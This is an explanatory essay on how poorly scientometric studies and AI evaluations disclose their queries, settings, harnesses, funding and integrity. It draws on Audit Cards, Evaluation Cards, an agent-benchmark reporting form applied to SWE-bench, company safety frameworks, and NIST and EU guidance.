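Omitting the search date or the exact query can make a result hard to reproduce. A search for papers from 2020 finds fewer on 1 January 2021 than on 30 June 2021, because databases take months to add recent papers. One study of research on solid waste left out the quotation marks around the phrase in its query and found almost twice as many papers as it should have. Outsiders can spot such a mistake only if the paper includes the query.

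Naming the parts of the database matters because the Web of Science Core Collection contains ten databases and institutions subscribe to different parts and years, so two researchers can run the same query on the same day and get different results. Liu examined 243 papers from 2017 and 2018 that used the Core Collection, all in information and library science journals, whose contributors should know the database better than most. Only 48% of the papers named the parts they had used, according to Yeung's *A revisit to the specification of sub-datasets and corresponding coverage timespans*. Huang and colleagues, who include Liu, still called the failure to name them a prominent problem in 2025, but they relied on the same count.

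Cobo, Dehdarirad and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the reproducibility of scientometric analyses*, read 285 articles from the 2017 volume of the journal *Scientometrics* and recorded what each one provided:

| Item | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Steps of the analysis | 98% |
| Period covered | 91% |
| Search strategy | 85% |
| Types of document included | 70% |
| Dataset | 8% |
| Source code, among articles with custom software | 26% |

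An article counted as reproducible if it provided the steps, the search strategy and the dataset. Only 22 articles (7.7%) did. About 23 articles shared a dataset, so the other two requirements excluded hardly any of those.

This count covers only what authors disclosed, and nobody tried to rerun the 22 analyses. Cobo and colleagues were also lenient about the steps, accepting any article that set out a method. The true share of reproducible articles could therefore be lower. The sample is also a single volume of one journal, so it cannot represent the whole field.

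Licences explain only some of the missing data. Of the 285 articles, 79% used a licensed database, but Cobo and colleagues point out that authors could have posted the papers' DOIs, their permanent identifiers, without breaking the licence. Cobo's team did this for its own study. Database licences also don't prevent authors from naming the software they used, but 42% of the articles did not name it.

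### Audit Cards: who ran the test, and on what terms

The proposed forms for reporting AI evaluations cover different things. The one in *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mainly covers the circumstances of an evaluation. For each of its six features, the evaluator should justify the choices made and state any assumptions and limitations.

One study scored 20 reports on frontier models that developers and outside evaluators published from 2023 to 2025. For each feature, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account.

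| Feature | What the evaluator should report | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Expertise, track record and possible biases | 0.75 |
| What | The system, the purpose of the test, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The set-up and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Type of access to the model, time, computing and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the evaluators, and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
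| Review | Independent review, a contact for corrections and a plain summary | 1.10 |

The average for integrity comes from three of the 20 reports, which scored one point each. These three, all from developers, mostly described arrangements with people hired to provide human scores for comparison rather than with the evaluators. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored nothing on integrity, although readers rely on these organisations for independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions of September 2026 cover much of this missing information.

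The scores measure only disclosure. A report that admitted it had had no outside review, and explained why, would get full marks for review.

### Evaluation Cards: the settings behind each score

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database that collects scores from leaderboards, developers and other evaluators. Scores are organized in a hierarchy, from the benchmark family down to the exact subset and metric, so readers can tell apart results that share a name. Each benchmark has a record with 28 fields, including its goals, scoring rules and known limitations. In June 2026, the median benchmark had 10.7% of this information.

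For each score, the database checks up to eight items that someone would need to rerun the test. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, a guide from the group behind the database, defines them:

| Item | What the record should give | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Temperature or a similar setting | The model writes out its answer |
| Output length | A limit on tokens or messages | The model writes out its answer |
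| Reasoning budget | Effort level or number of tokens | Reasoning runs |
| Harness | Its name | All runs |
| Harness version | Its version number | All runs |
| Test set | The subset, or the number of items | All runs |
| Context handling | How the harness shortens a long history | Agent runs |
| Attempts | The number of attempts or repeated runs | Agent runs |

EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that, on 11 November 2026, 78% of results lacked at least one item that applied to them. A result here is any combination of model, benchmark, subset and metric that has a score. The site counts 134,652 scores for its other checks, and if the same total applies here, about 105,000 results were incomplete. Output length was missing from 77% of results and decoding from 76%, so most evaluators could improve their record considerably by publishing these two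 settings.

The 78% mostly measures what third parties disclose, not what AI companies disclose, because 92% of the scores come from third parties. Even if every developer's score were incomplete, about 76% of the third parties' scores would also have to be incomplete (70 / 92).

The figure could be too high or too low. The check counts a setting as missing if the evaluator published it but nobody entered it in the database. But if a record does not show whether a run involved reasoning or an agent, the check skips the items that depend on this, so an evaluator who discloses less can face fewer requirements.

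In June, Reuel and colleagues reported that 96.5% of 50,461 results lacked at least one item. The coalition has since changed the definition, so the drop to 78% does not show that reporting improved. The June version required a temperature and an output limit for every result, while the current one accepts alternatives and makes exceptions.

In the June data, both the developer and a third party had reported a score for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the developers' reports had 0.0% of the basic setup fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for the third parties' reports. Some of this gap may exist because nobody copied settings from the developers' announcements into the data, but both figures are very low.

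Several organisations had reported scores for the same model on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (52%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since a single question on a test as short as the AIME can change the score by more than that.

### A form for tests of AI agents

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, proposed a more detailed form for agents. They had spent an afternoon trying to find out why two reports gave scores about ten points apart for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, and still could not tell which one to cite. Their form has five fields:

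- **Benchmark identity:** the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks, and the version of the grader.
- **Harness:** its name and version, the system prompt or a hash of it, the tools, the rule for stopping, and a hash of the software environment.
- **Inference settings:** the model, the software or service that ran it, the sampling method, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them, any random seed, and the date.
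- **Cost:** tokens, tool calls, time and money.
- **Failures:** how many tasks failed for each reason, such as a refusal, a timeout or a faulty tool call.

The date matters because companies can change the model behind a name without telling customers. The environment hash serves a similar purpose, since a maintainer can replace a software package and keep its label.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each field. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or gave an environment hash. One person did all the scoring, and the papers were not developers' release reports, so the results are weak evidence of what AI companies disclose.

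Other forms overlap with this one. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal despite its name, includes the languages and types of input tested. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) checked 55 papers on systems built around language models and found that 75% omitted their controls for randomness and 61% omitted records of the systems' intermediate steps.

#### The form filled in for SWE-bench

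The original SWE-bench paper introduced the larger set of tasks from which SWE-bench Verified comes. Its best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks, or about 45. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's entries for the paper show what a reader can learn about that result:

| Field | What the paper discloses | What is missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 2,294 tasks, and the rule for passing | Versions of the tasks and the grader | 0.5 |
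| Harness | A prompt template | Tools, a detailed stopping rule, the environment | 0 |
| Inference settings | The model always picks the likeliest next token, with one attempt per task | Seed, date, and the software that ran the open model | 0.5 |
| Cost | Computing used to train one model | Tokens, time and money spent on the test | 0 |
| Failures | Examples of typical mistakes | The number of each kind | 0 |

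The total is 0.20 out of 1. The harness score is harsh because the paper tested models with a plain prompt, so it had no tools to describe. Moghadasi and Ghaderi admit that another auditor could have marked the field not applicable.

They also applied one of their rules inconsistently. Under that rule, a paper gets full marks for inference settings if it states the sampling method and the number of attempts. The SWE-bench paper states both but got half marks because it did not name the software that ran its open model. The AgentBench paper left out the same detail but got full marks. Applying the rule as written to both papers would raise the SWE-bench paper's total to 0.30.

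Filling in the missing entries would make the test easier to repeat, but Anthropic has since retired Claude 2. The form also has no field for recording whether the tests reject correct solutions or whether the model saw the answers in training. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of these two problems.

The form would have helped in some later disputes more than in others. The list of tools would have saved Mavrin most of the work of reconstructing a harness for gpt-oss-20b. But OpenAI's score for o3 would have passed the check on the task set, because the rules accept the number of tasks, 477, without a list of the 23 left out. For Claude Fable 5, the form would have recorded refusals but not which answers came from Opus 4.8.

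### Company policies and official guidance

These forms are voluntary, and companies promise little in their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the non-profit SaferAI's ratings of 12 AI companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic scored highest on letting third parties replicate its evaluations, with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%. Both companies still decide for themselves whether to involve outsiders. All 12 scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

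The ratings cover what companies had promised in writing by December 2025. A company can do more than its policy requires, as several did in early 2026 when they gave METR access to internal models. Companies may have a legal reason to keep their promises vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

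Government guidance on benchmarks is voluntary too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 for developers, companies that use AI and third-party evaluators. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. An international network of government institutes published its own guide in July (NAAIMES, 2026), which does not cover interpreting results. For problems specific to agents, such as harness design, it refers readers to other sources, including NIST's guide. Undisclosed settings can change scores the most in tests of agents.

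Staufer and colleagues compared the rules of six jurisdictions and found that only the EU's covered all the principles and features in their form. For the EU, they assessed the AI Act together with a draft of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the final Code, from July 2025, companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. The report includes evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

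Five samples show what a test looks like but are too few to recompute its score. The public gets less information than the AI Office because companies publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information from it.

### Objections to full disclosure

Publishing a test's questions lets them leak into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) notes that most popular benchmarks have a fixed public set of questions. Replacing the questions regularly makes training on them harder, but evaluators then have to retest older models to keep scores comparable. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

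Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, as the errors in FrontierMath's private problems showed. The risk of leaks is a reason to withhold the questions and answers, but not other information such as the eight items in Evaluation Cards, none of which would reveal a question. An evaluator could also publish a hash of the task set with the score and release the tasks after retiring the test, so that outsiders could confirm they were the original tasks and look for mistakes.

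Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to publish, even after they are no longer used. A question about how to make a pathogen more infectious, published with its correct answer, could help someone do it. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details, which an official body or an embedded evaluator could still inspect. But this danger cannot explain the largest gaps they found, because disclosing who paid the evaluators, or how many days they had access to the model, would not help anyone build a weapon.

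Paperwork also takes time from testing, which matters when a team has three days with a model. To save that time, Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote short additions that make two open-source harnesses fill in the form after each run. Their program for checking the forms detects missing entries but not implausible ones, such as a temperature of 999.

A form also covers only the scores that someone chose to publish. Baack and colleagues looked at 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, which highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A developer could document every published score perfectly but leave out the tests on which its model did badly, and readers would not know.

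Finally, even a complete reporting form does not supply the underlying data. OpenAI could publish every setting and error rate for the classifier behind its mental-health estimates, but outsiders would still need the conversations to recompute those estimates.
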